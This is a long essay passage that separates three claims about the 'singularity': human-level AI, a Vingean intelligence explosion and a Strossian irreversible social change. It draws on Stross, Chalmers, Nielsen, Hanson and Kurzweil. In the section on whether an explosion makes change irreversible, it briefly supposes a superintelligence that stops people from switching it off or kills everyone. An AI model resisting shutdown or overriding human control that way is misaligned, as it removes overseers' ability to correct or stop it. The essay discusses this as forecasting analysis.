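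Stross's comments outside the novels fit the reconstruction fairly well, because he often points to enormous changes that don't involve superhuman minds. In 2003 he said the mobile phone was as socially revolutionary as the car, because it connects people, whereas a landline connects places. He thought a computer scientist from 1960 could work out the design of a mobile phone but would struggle to grasp what it had done to society. In 2009 he called the move to cities the big story of the century. Technoccult's *Charlie Stross's The 21st century FAQ* (2009) reproduces his reasoning that most people have lived in towns and cities since about 2005, and that at the current pace about 99% will do so some time after 2100.

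### Stross's case against the singularity

Readers of *Accelerando* often assumed that Stross believed in the singularity. He corrected them in a June 2011 essay, *Three arguments against the singularity*, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He thought it unlikely that AI would ever improve itself to godlike powers, but admitted that he could not prove it never would.

Stross argues that superintelligent AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and it survived because it helped a particular kind of primate survive. Much of what comes with it is useless to a machine and unwelcome to the machine's owner. People want computers that understand language and take hints, not a self-driving car that argues about the destination or a robot housekeeper that watches television all day. He concludes that developers will leave out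 laziness, emotional instability and motives of the machine's own, and that human-equivalent AI will therefore probably never arrive.

He also gave an ethical reason. If a program were conscious, switching it off might be murder, and evolving conscious programs by trial and error might be worse. Societies already restrict destructive research on human embryos, and he thought they might also restrict research on nearly autonomous minds.

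Stross also described a kind of AI that would avoid both problems, an idea he took from the novelist Karl Schroeder. Its sense of self would centre on the person it served, so it would experience that person's needs as its own. He thought such an AI would be extremely unlikely to raise its own intelligence for new purposes.

The second argument was about uploading, the copying of human minds into computers. Stross thought this might be possible, but expected a religious war over it, since a successful upload would imply that people have no immortal soul. He also suspected that simulating a mind would be easier than simulating the body and surroundings it needs. The third argument was about the idea that we already live in a simulation, which he dismissed because nobody inside one could test it. Neither argument bears much on whether AI can take off.

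Stross concluded from this that there would be no hard takeoff, no slow takeoff and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind. He therefore rejected both strong AI and the Vingean Singularity. He still expected machines to reshape everyday life, with "increasingly solicitous machines defining our environment" that have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

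### How the argument has fared

Stross's forecast of attentive machines has proved very accurate. Computers in 2011 mostly needed exact commands, but today's AI models recognise what people want from a vague request. Strong AI has not arrived and nobody has observed an accelerating loop, so Stross has not been proved wrong about those either.

His reasons have held up less well. Several companies openly want AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks, and OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous". One of the first commenters on the essay anticipated this. He distrusted any argument that nobody will want to build a thing, because he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build it tomorrow.

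The essay also treats human-equivalent ability as if it came with consciousness, laziness and personal ambition. A reader questioned this in the comments, granting that consciousness might be necessary for things people do want, such as driving a car, playing chess or understanding language. But the reader thought this increasingly unlikely, because computers had already done half of these without it. If ability doesn't require consciousness, a lack of demand for conscious machines won't stop anyone from building very able ones.

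The comparison with the right hand is weak for a similar reason. An AI with no wishes of its own can still take part in recursive self-improvement if its owners want a better AI and tell it to help. Something like this happens at Anthropic, which says Claude leads some of its AI research because people assign it that work. The claim "no slow takeoff" therefore looks much less certain than it did in 2011, though it could still be right.

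Stross has not changed his mind. In a November 2023 passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he complained that rich technologists read dystopian novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He said science-fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists. In comments on the LessWrong post about *Accelerando*, written in or before February 2026, he called current AI a hype bubble and said he was "pretty certain" it would burst within a few months. He also described belief in the singularity as a re-implementation of Christianity, much as Boris did in 2002, and corrected the post's view of the novel as fairly optimistic by pointing out that most of humanity is dead by chapter 8.

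In August 2026 he wrote that he saw no reason to think language models are sentient, because they are word-association mechanisms without bodies. oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026) quotes his explanation that people think otherwise because humans evolved to look for a mind behind events, such as a lion behind a missing gazelle, and do the same with text.

Nobody has shown that language models are sentient, so Stross may well be right that they aren't, and his warning against inferring a mind from fluent text is sound. But "word association" is a poor description of systems that prove long-standing conjectures, however they do it. The forecasts' resemblance to Christianity doesn't settle whether they are true. On the bubble, another commenter replied that the dot-com crash had not stopped the internet from taking over later. A crash in AI shares would leave the Strossian question open,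 because investors can lose money on a technology that remains in wide use.

### Why there may be no way back

A society can always return to an earlier state by collapsing. Vinge's "Wheel of Time", in which disasters repeatedly destroy civilisation, would undo the industrial revolution many times over. So "irreversible" has to mean that going back would require sacrifices people could not accept. Three things can increase those sacrifices.

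Knowledge is one thing that can make a change hard to reverse, because people can dismantle a machine but can't easily forget how to build it. Knowledge alone doesn't force anyone to keep using a technology, though. Airlines gave up supersonic passenger flight in 2003, when Concorde retired, although engineers still knew how to build supersonic aircraft. But because people can return to a technology they know how to build, abandoning it is fragile, especially if a rival might take it up after everyone else has stopped.

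Dependence is a stronger barrier. If a technology lets a country feed ten million people where the old methods fed one million, going back means finding food for the other nine million somewhere else or letting them die. The barrier grows with the population, so a change that was easy to reverse in its first century may be impossible to reverse in its tenth.

The third is the difficulty of switching back, which includes rebuilding old equipment and relearning lost skills. Part of this difficulty comes from other people's choices. Suppose everyone in a town drives and rates their life at 10. The buses have stopped and the local shops have closed because everyone drives, so anyone who gave up driving while the others continued would rate their life at 4. If the whole town gave up driving, the buses and shops would return and everyone would rate their life at 12, but no resident has a reason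 to stop first.

That situation looks permanent to the people in it, but a government can sometimes end it. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in September 1967, a switch that no driver could have made alone. If the residents had rated the old life at 8, coordination would not have helped, because they would not have wanted to return. A technology can therefore persist because people are trapped or because they like it, but they experience it as a loss of choice only when they are trapped.

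*Accelerando* suggests that change can also destroy what the old way of life needed, even for people who refuse the new technology. Some of the novel's humans reject every enhancement and shut themselves away in hill forts, but their neighbours are meanwhile dismantling Mercury and surrounding the Sun with computers.

### How deep is deep enough?

One objection to the broad sense is that if it covers every important invention, the word "singularity" means almost nothing. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) quotes a guest post on Stross's blog in which Naam observed that shifting definitions had already weakened the word. In an online discussion with Cory Doctorow (2012), Stross guessed that 80% of the world of 2022 already existed, that another 18% was visible in laboratories and company plans, and that the last 2% was very hard to predict. He also advised forecasters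 to pencil in "something huge and unexpected" every ten years. If each of those surprises counted as a singularity, the next one would always be less than a decade away, and forecasting it would take no skill.

Giving the claim a threshold answers most of the complaint. A reasonable threshold has two parts. First, most people in the society must depend on the change, whether or not they use the technology themselves. Second, giving it up within 30 years, without an equally good replacement, would have to either kill at least a tenth of the population or cut average income by at least half. The Great Depression reduced American output by more than a quarter, so halving income is a severe test.

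The exact figures are arbitrary, and someone else could sensibly choose a twentieth or a third, but they make the claim testable. It is false if most people turn out to have managed without the technology all along, or if a society gives it up with a smaller loss than the threshold. The same invention can meet the threshold in one place but not in another.

Farming is clearly irreversible for the world as a whole. Before it began, the world probably held no more than about ten million people, and it now holds more than eight billion. If everyone returned to foraging, there would be food for perhaps one person in 800. But the Moriori, whose Polynesian ancestors were farmers, did give up farming. They settled the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, about 500 years ago, found that their tropical crops would not grow there, and lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. They could do this because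 there were only a couple of thousand of them and the sea was full of food.

The adoption of writing has been reversed at least once. The palaces of Mycenaean Greece kept records of livestock, rations and taxes in a script called Linear B. When the palaces fell, around 1200 BC, writing disappeared from mainland Greece for roughly four centuries, until Greeks adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The loss did little harm to ordinary people, because only a few scribes had ever used the script and the officials who needed the records had gone. It also shows that a society can lose an important skill if few enough people have it.

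If writing disappeared today, income would surely fall by more than half. More than four in five adults can read, and even those who can't depend on medicine, law, banking and engineering, which would hardly work without written records. Writing had existed for thousands of years before it became irreversible for most people, so the date of an invention can be a very poor guide to the date of a Strossian singularity.

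Even a widely used technology can be reversible. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), the historian Richard Bulliet described how carts almost vanished from the Middle East and North Africa, mainly between the third and seventh centuries AD, and stayed rare for more than a thousand years. People still knew about the wheel, and potters went on using it, but camels carried goods more cheaply than carts, without roads and with much less wood. Wheeled transport failed the second part of the threshold, even though it had looked like a permanent part of the region's civilisation, because going back to pack animals saved money.

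### Was the industrial revolution the singularity?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the singularity has already happened. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the end of 1918. He finds all the usual signs in that period. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not predict where it would go. Human life changed in ways that disoriented people. Railways and telegraphs overcame ancient limits of distance and time, and people joined themselves to machines.

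Shalizi finds something like an inhuman intelligence in the markets and bureaucracies of the period. They process information on a vast scale, absorb more and more of the world, and operate without regard for people, including the people who make them up. He stresses that they are not intelligent as humans are. Vinge would not have accepted them as a singularity, because he insisted on superhuman intelligence. But they show how much of what people fear from a future singularity can happen without a superhuman mind.

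Industrialisation qualifies under both Shalizi's checklist and the threshold, but for different reasons. The checklist covers speed, strangeness and unpredictability, not whether people could have gone back. By 1914 Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat and paid for its imports largely with manufactured goods, investments and services that an industrial economy had made possible, so giving up industry would have meant hunger. The world became dependent on industry somewhat later. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that nitrogen fertiliser from factories fed nearly half of all people. If that fertiliser were lost, eating less meat and wasting less food would help, but hardly enough to keep deaths below a tenth of the population.

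DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with Shalizi about the event but not about when it ended. DeLong, an economic historian, argues that before about 1800 the economy changed so slowly that it was only a backdrop to history, and life at the end of a century was much like life at its beginning. He divides what followed into two stages: 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns into which the world is likely to grow. Nearly everyone used to farm, weave or dig, but in the richest places only a small and shrinking minority still does.

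Most people have not completed this transition. DeLong reckoned in 2013 that at least a quarter of humanity still lived much as its pre-industrial ancestors had, and that only a tenth lived in countries where income per head was above $20,000 a year. So when this singularity happened depends on the place as well as the definition. A British factory worker in 1914 had already gone through it, while a subsistence farmer in 2013 might not have, although the farmer's neighbours, and perhaps the farmer too, relied on factory-made fertiliser and vaccines.

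The novelist Terry Bisson reaches a similar conclusion by comparing lifetimes. He writes in *The Singularity* that his mother's generation was born into a world of firelight and horses and died in one connected by electronics, while people his own age will die in much the same world they were born into. He thinks progress has already followed an S-curve and is flattening. AI makes the flattening doubtful, but Bisson's main point doesn't depend on it, because a change can slow down or stop and still be irreversible, as farming was.

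Hanson has tried to measure these transitions. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he describes the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes, each with a roughly steady doubling time.

| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double | Growth over a 60-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | About 0.02% |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 5% |
| Industry | About 15 years | Sixteenfold |

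The last column follows from the doubling times and explains why DeLong's backdrop became the main action. People could not have noticed a 5% change over a lifetime amid good and bad harvests, but a sixteenfold change would have been obvious.

Growth sped up by a factor of 60 to 250 or more at each transition. Hanson calculated that if another transition followed the same pattern, the economy would soon double every week to every month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Two past transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the pattern doesn't show that a third is due. Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause of one, but the classification depends only on output, which suits the Strossian sense.

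Growth modes measure speed, so they can't establish on their own that a change is permanent, but they help explain why it is. Growth that supports a larger population is much harder to reverse than growth that provides luxuries. In the farming era, most of the extra output fed more people rather than making each person richer, and those people could not have survived without farms. Industry raised both population and income per person.

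### Is AI irreversible yet?

More than a billion people, or roughly one in eight, now use AI. That is fast adoption for a technology few people had tried before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. But many users ask AI for things they did another way four years ago and could do that way again. Most people in most countries don't yet depend on AI for food, income or basic services, so the first part of the threshold has not been met.

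The best evidence about how hard it is to switch away from a technology comes from a report that the Republican chairs of two US House committees published in November 2026. It covers American companies that use Chinese AI models with downloadable weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) says that these companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and that they chose the models for being cheap, capable and easy to customise. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years.

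This is evidence that AI is becoming hard to remove, but it is weaker than it sounds. The report argues for restrictions on Chinese models, which gives it a reason to stress how quickly the chance to remove them is disappearing. More importantly, it wants companies to replace Chinese models with American ones, not to stop using AI. If swapping one model for another takes years, learning to work without any model would presumably take longer, but nobody has measured how much longer. "Years" is also well within the 30-year threshold, so AI would still count as removable even if removing it were slow and expensive.

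Downloadable weights make the knowledge in an AI model unusually hard to lose. Once thousands of people have copied a model, no government can recall it, and nobody needs to relearn anything to use it. Supersonic flight, by contrast, required a factory and a trained workforce. But running a model requires computers, and the most capable models need advanced chips that wear out and that very few companies can make. If production of those chips stopped, people would still have the files but would gradually lose the means to run the largest models.

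Dependence on AI is furthest along in software. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the code, and engineers struggle to review it as fast as Claude writes it. If such a company gave up AI, its staff would have to maintain a great deal of code that no person had written and some that no person had read closely. For now, it could hire from the many programmers who learned the trade before AI could do it. They will retire over the next few decades, and if their successors never learn to work without AI, giving it up may go from expensive in 2026 to impractical by 2050. Something similar could happen in translation, law and medicine.

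The phrase "economic singularity" has returned with a narrower meaning. According to an article quoted on oook.info, Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides used it in a December 2025 essay for a future where AI does most intellectual work well enough to transform the economy within the decade. They contrasted this with the view that AI is a normal technology whose adoption will take decades. Their signs of an economic singularity include job losses across many industries, the ruin of famous companies and data centres that stay busy for years. These are sensible measures of disruption, which Rochard's World would also have shown, but they don't measure whether people could still go back.

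AI had not caused a Strossian singularity by December 2026, judged by the two-part threshold. Most people don't depend on it, and a world that gave it up over 30 years would lose many benefits but wouldn't starve or lose half its income. AI could meet the threshold without becoming any more intelligent if hospitals, power grids and farms came to rely on it and the people who knew the older methods retired. The clearest early sign that the change was becoming irreversible would be organisations failing to return to their old procedures during AI outages lasting weeks, because they could no longer find anyone who remembered them.

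## Does any one of the claims imply another?

One claim implies another only if no coherent scenario makes the first true and the second false. A claim can make another likely without implying it. Even if AI became no more intelligent, it could become impossible to give up, so a Strossian singularity does not require strong AI or a Vingean Singularity. It is harder to judge whether strong AI or a Vingean Singularity implies a Strossian singularity, or whether either of the first two implies the other.

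Farming and industry already count as Strossian singularities, so the Strossian claim is true over the whole of history. To make the comparison interesting, this section limits each claim to the rest of this century. The claims are then that strong AI will arrive by 2100, that the Vingean Singularity will happen by 2100, and that some *new* technology will become irreversible by 2100.

### Human-level AI that improves slowly

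Suppose engineers copy a human brain in such detail that a computer running the copy thinks as well as the original person. That would be strong AI, but there would be no obvious way to make it more intelligent. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that beyond a certain point, a better copy of a brain is only a more faithful copy. He compares this with biological reproduction, which also produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

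Engineers could still run many copies, or run them faster, and Chalmers thinks this would help them find another route to higher intelligence. How much it helped would depend on the cost of running the copies. Suppose 50,000 people do AI research and a copy as good as one of them costs $2 million a year to run. A company that spent $1 billion a year on copies would add the equivalent of 500 researchers, an increase of 1%.

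In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He predicted superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth. One of his main arguments is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns tasks. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped them improve their own learning method, and the improvements to it had come from people. Humans, too, find it much easier to learn a new skill than to learn how to learn better. Walsh concluded that to reach superhuman AI, we might have to "program much of this painfully ourselves".

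His example is out of date, because a speech recogniser could not do AI research but today's models do part of it. METR credits them with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The distinction behind it is still useful, because models could do more of the work without finding a better way to learn. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They report that in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

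Strong AI does not imply a Vingean Singularity. Even an AI that could do all the research might improve slowly if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its ability to find them.

### A loop that speeds up before AI reaches the human level

Many models of an explosion treat human-level AI as the starting gun. In Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, AI's level A grows at a rate that depends on the intelligence of the engineer. While the engineer is a human of intelligence I, the equation is

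A′ = k · I · A

and growth is exponential. When A reaches I, the AI takes over as engineer. The equation becomes

A′ = k · A²

and A reaches infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov illustrates this with processors that double in performance every 18 months and a human level 100 times above the starting point. AI then takes about ten years to reach the human level and only about two more to reach infinity.

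But the switch doesn't have to happen at the human level. Kendiukhov notes that faster-than-exponential growth could begin earlier if AI were better at developing AI than at tasks in general. Chalmers agrees in principle, though he finds it unclear whether any system below the human level could do this. Walsh argues that human intelligence is one point on a long spectrum and that nothing makes it a natural tipping point. He meant this as an objection to the singularity, but it also removes a reason to think an intelligence explosion must wait for strong AI.

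For example, AI might choose experiments, write the code and interpret the results better than any human researcher, with each generation arriving sooner than the last, but still be unable to run a school for a year. The recent speed-up at Anthropic looks a little like the beginning of this. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to messier work.

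An accelerating research loop becomes a Vingean Singularity only once it produces greater-than-human intelligence. Even then, strong AI might be missing for a while, because a superintelligence has to surpass people in *nearly* every field, whereas strong AI has to match them in every field. Chalmers distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, from the other capacities that people care about. Programming ability could grow explosively without any gain in wisdom. But a superb programmer could build a wise machine without being wise itself, as long as it knew how. The missing abilities would therefore probably follow, unless they depended on something that design skill can't speed up, such as watching how hundreds of schools develop over ten years.

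Enhanced human minds, which Vinge also allowed for, are another way to have a Vingean Singularity without strong AI. Chalmers expects enhancement to be a first stage at best, because biological brains are slow and their architecture may limit them. A Vingean Singularity without strong AI is coherent, but this situation might not last long, because enhanced researchers would be better at building strong AI.

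### Changes that need no AI, and AI that changes little

Past Strossian singularities happened without AI, and a future one could too. Suppose people build factories that make cheap food from air, water and electricity, and the population grows to twice what farms could feed. Giving up the factories would then leave half of humanity without food. This scenario requires neither a machine that can think nor any intelligence greater than today's, so a Strossian singularity implies neither of the other two claims.

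Strong AI might also leave society largely unchanged. If a machine could do any professional's job but cost $5,000 an hour to run, companies might use it only for drug design and a few very large lawsuits. If they lost access to it, they would go back to employing people. Governments could produce a similar result by allowing only a few such machines, all in guarded buildings.

These scenarios are coherent, but they would be hard to sustain until 2100. A hundredfold fall in price would bring $5,000 an hour down to $50, and the price of computing has fallen much further since the 1950s. Restrictions would have to hold in every country that could build the machines. Cheap human-level AI could also have huge effects without becoming more intelligent, because people can copy software in minutes, while a human professional takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

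Slow institutions are a more likely reason for AI's effects to arrive late. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They also ask whether testing can become faster, perhaps through computer simulation. Their argument therefore gives a reason to expect delay rather than little change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contrasts AI as a "normal" technology with AI as a superintelligent species. The essay counts electricity as normal. Yet a modern country that gave up electricity within 30 years, with nothing to replace it, would surely lose more than half its income. A technology can therefore be normal in their sense and still cause a Strossian singularity.

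### Would an explosion make irreversible change nearly certain?

Of the three claims, a Vingean Singularity is the most likely to imply another, a Strossian singularity. An intelligence explosion could produce many powerful inventions at once, and society would only have to become dependent on one of them. Rivals would have strong reasons to keep using whatever they had gained. A superintelligence might also prevent people from going back, or make the change irreversible by killing everyone.

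But dependence takes time to develop, and an explosion might be very quick. Suppose one begins in 2035 and governments shut down the computers 18 months later. Nearly everyone who worked as a farmer, doctor or programmer before 2035 is still alive and remembers how to do the job, and the population has barely grown. If no copies of the AI survive, people could resume their old lives with some losses, because the speed that made events impossible to predict would also have left no time for dependence to develop.

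This escape requires several unlikely things. The superintelligence must let people switch it off or be unable to stop them. It also requires that nobody keeps a secret copy, that no government restarts the work to gain an advantage over the others, and that the machines did no lasting damage in those 18 months.

Change could remain reversible in other ways. The explosion might be narrow, with AI becoming extraordinarily good at programming but not much better at biology or engineering. It might run short of energy or money before it affected much outside the laboratory. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature end because resources run out, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI. A superintelligence could also keep the old ways of life available, for instance by ensuring people still learned to farm and practise medicine without its help.

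Irreversible change seems nearly certain if an explosion continues in the open for several decades, but much less certain if it lasts for months and people can still stop it. This matters to anyone who hopes to keep a choice open, because people might understand least about what is happening when they could most easily go back.

### The eight combinations

Some people hold positions close to one of these combinations, and others leave several open. Clark, who told economists to expect significant, rapid change, comes closest to accepting all three claims.

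| Strong AI | Vingean Singularity | New Strossian singularity | How it might happen by 2100 | Coherent? | Who comes close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | AI speeds up its own development, and people come to depend on inventions that nobody foresaw | Yes | Vinge in 1993, Clark |
| Yes | Yes | No | Governments shut an explosion down after 18 months, and people resume their old lives | Barely | |
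| Yes | No | Yes | AI matches people but improves slowly, and hospitals and farms forget how to work without it | Yes | Walsh, if the effects he expects are permanent; Kapoor and colleagues leave room for it |
| Yes | No | No | AI matches people but stays too expensive or restricted for wide use | Yes, but hard to sustain | Walsh, if the effects stay modest |
| No | Yes | Yes | Enhanced people, or AI that lacks a few human abilities, change the world beyond prediction | Yes, but strong AI would probably follow | Vinge, on amplifying human intelligence |
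| No | Yes | No | Enhanced people change the world beyond prediction, then give up their enhancements without building strong AI | Barely | |
| No | No | Yes | Factory-made food doubles the population, or people come to depend on AI that never matches them | Yes | Kapoor and colleagues leave room for it; perhaps Stross |
| No | No | No | AI stops improving and remains easy to give up | Yes | Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams" |

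Both of the combinations marked "barely" have a Vingean Singularity that leaves no permanent change behind it.

Walsh appears twice because his 2016 paper doesn't settle how much society would change. He thought AI's effects might be less dramatic without a singularity than optimists or pessimists predicted, but he still expected a large impact on work and war.

Kapoor and colleagues appear twice because they call AI transformative without assuming superintelligence. They take very seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the human and organisational obstacles in its way. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, so their position doesn't rule out the first row, but they reject the idea that superintelligence would simply sweep the obstacles aside. "Transformative" is also weaker than "irreversible", and they don't say that people could never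 give AI up.

### Chalmers's argument, one premise at a time

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified form, the argument goes like this:

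1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give a talk on the argument, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define the three terms and had hedged every premise. The published paper defines the terms. It also limits what can count as a defeater, since the argument would be almost empty if "absent defeaters" meant "unless something prevents it". A law of diminishing returns, for example,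 would make the third premise false rather than count as a defeater.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to build a working copy. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. We can't infer from either reason how much further a machine could go. The first gives especially little support to the second premise, because Chalmers says that copying a brain doesn't by itself lead to anything more intelligent.

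To support the second premise, Chalmers argues that people will probably reach AI through a method that they can extend, such as machine learning. They could then improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Walsh questions why an improvement should come soon, when learning algorithms often stop getting better at a task however much researchers adjust them. Developers have repeatedly extended the same broad methods since 2016, which supports Chalmers's argument but doesn't guarantee that those methods will work beyond the human level.

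The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If each machine is δ times as intelligent as the one that designed it, n generations multiply intelligence by δⁿ. A hundredfold increase therefore takes

n = log 100 / log δ

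generations. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, δ is 1.1 and n is about 48.3, so 49 generations are enough. They would take about four years at one a month and nearly half a century at one a year. The thesis alone therefore doesn't show that superintelligence will come soon. For that, Chalmers adds the separate assumption that the machines run on much faster hardware than human brains.

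He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis, but that a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention was more likely to keep the explosion from happening. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he adds that the laboratories could choose to stop or that others could stop them.

Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that superintelligence will exist. A Vingean Singularity also requires change to happen too fast for people to predict, and a Strossian singularity requires people to be unable to go back. Each of these requirements would need another premise, with its own evidence.

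### Multiplying the steps

Michael Nielsen, the physicist who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, later suggested a way to put numbers on such a chain. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides Vinge's forecast into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
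- C: this transforms the world enormously.

The probability of the whole sequence is

p(C) = p(A) · p(B | A) · p(C | B)

where p(B | A) means the probability of B if A happens. If each factor is 0.1, the result is 0.001, or one in a thousand. If each is 0.9, the result is 0.73. So two people who differ moderately about every step can differ more than 700-fold about the conclusion.

Nielsen's own range is a little narrower, from 0.2% to just over 70%. He thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors, but he put the last one between 0.2 and 0.9. He considered both ends of the resulting range extreme and thought a moderate person would estimate between 1% and 50%. Anyone with a much lower figure would need to know some deep reason why one of the steps must fail, and he didn't believe anybody knew of one.

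The second and third factors have to be conditional. If people build human-level AI in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, it rapidly improves itself in 40 of those 50, and the world is transformed in 36 of those 40, then the factors are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, which matches the 36 futures in 100. The overall probabilities of the three events are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.36. Multiplying these as if the events were independent gives 0.072, a fifth of the correct figure. The 0.4 already includes the doubt about whether AI will arrive, so multiplying it by 0.5 counts that doubt twice.

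A reader of Nielsen's essay objected that it is always possible to add another step, such as whether the new minds will take any interest in the physical world. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing, because dividing p(C | B) into two factors leaves their product the same. This is mathematically correct, but adding steps can change the numbers people choose. If every step automatically gets a value between 0.2 and 0.9, dividing one step into two lowers its range to between 0.04 and 0.81. A sceptic can therefore make any forecast look very unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Giving almost certain steps a probability near 1 avoids this problem.

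The same reader argued that Nielsen's lower limit for the last step should be 0.5, because superintelligent machines would be so likely to change the world. This would raise the resulting figure from 0.2% to 0.5%. Nielsen found the argument plausible and said he wouldn't object much to the higher figure.

Nielsen's formula works only if C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A. His definitions guarantee this, but the three claims about the singularity don't form such a chain. A Strossian singularity can happen with or without a Vingean one, so its probability has two parts:

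p(Strossian) = p(Strossian | Vingean) · p(Vingean) + p(Strossian | no Vingean) · p(no Vingean)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a Vingean Singularity a 30% chance of happening by 2100. They think there is a 90% chance of irreversible change if it happens, and a 40% chance that some other technology causes such change if it doesn't. They should then put the overall chance of irreversible change at 55% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4). So a person could reasonably doubt the Vingean claim and still think irreversible change more likely than not.

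### Why the claims might come true together anyway

People can expect all three claims to come true at about the same time without thinking that any one implies another. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes this view as a sequence in which AI soon automates most AI research, the resulting feedback loop quickly produces superintelligence, and superintelligence transforms the world shortly afterwards.

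The case for the first link is strong. A company that had an AI as good as the best human researchers could put it to work on AI the same day, without waiting for customers to adopt it or for hospitals and courts to approve it. The company could run many copies on computers it already owned. Companies are also training AI heavily in coding and mathematics, which AI research needs, so AI research may be among the first kinds of difficult work that AI masters. AI might then have been improving AI for years by the time it gained every other human ability.

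Competition makes a pause less likely, as Vinge argued in 1993. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call this a "competition explosion" and argue that belief in AI's power to transform society creates the pressure to compete. The claims may therefore come true together partly because powerful people expect them to. If those people expected only modest advantages from human-level AI, they would have less reason to use it immediately for AI research.

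The argument is weaker for a machine that only matches an average adult at everything. Such a machine would be strong AI by some definitions, but it couldn't do advanced AI research, because the average adult can't. A machine that matched the best people in every field could do that research. Much of the disagreement about whether strong AI leads to an explosion may come from people having different kinds of machine in mind.

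Even with excellent AI researchers, expensive experiments and diminishing returns could slow the loop. Williams finds these doubts persuasive but thinks they show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and social change more gradual than enthusiasts expect. If he is right, the three claims could come true in different decades of the same century. That would give people more time to intervene between the steps, but also more time to become dependent on AI.

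## How do forecasts go wrong when the claims are run together?

If the three claims could come true decades apart, a forecast is useful only when readers know which claim it gives a date for. People often lose track of which claim a forecast is about, including some who make or report forecasts for a living.

### Moving a date from one claim to another

For more than twenty years, Ray Kurzweil has predicted that computers will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. He gave both dates in *The Singularity Is Near* and kept them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

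Kurzweil based the later date on a calculation about computing power. He put the capacity of a human brain at about 10^16 calculations a second, or 10^26 for ten billion people, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computers would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year. Kurzweil wrote that the machines of the early 2030s, though already very powerful, would not amount to the Singularity, because they would not yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough.

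In October 2017 the website Futurism reported that Kurzweil expected the singularity by 2045. The article explained the singularity as the point when technology leads to machines smarter than people. Anyone who relied on that explanation would have placed smarter-than-human machines up to 16 years later than Kurzweil did.

Attaching 2029 to the Singularity is just as misleading. Suppose a machine matches human intelligence in 2029 and daily life in 2030 is much the same as before. Kurzweil will have been right about strong AI, and his date for the Singularity will still be 15 years away. A critic who had merged the two dates would think his forecast had failed.

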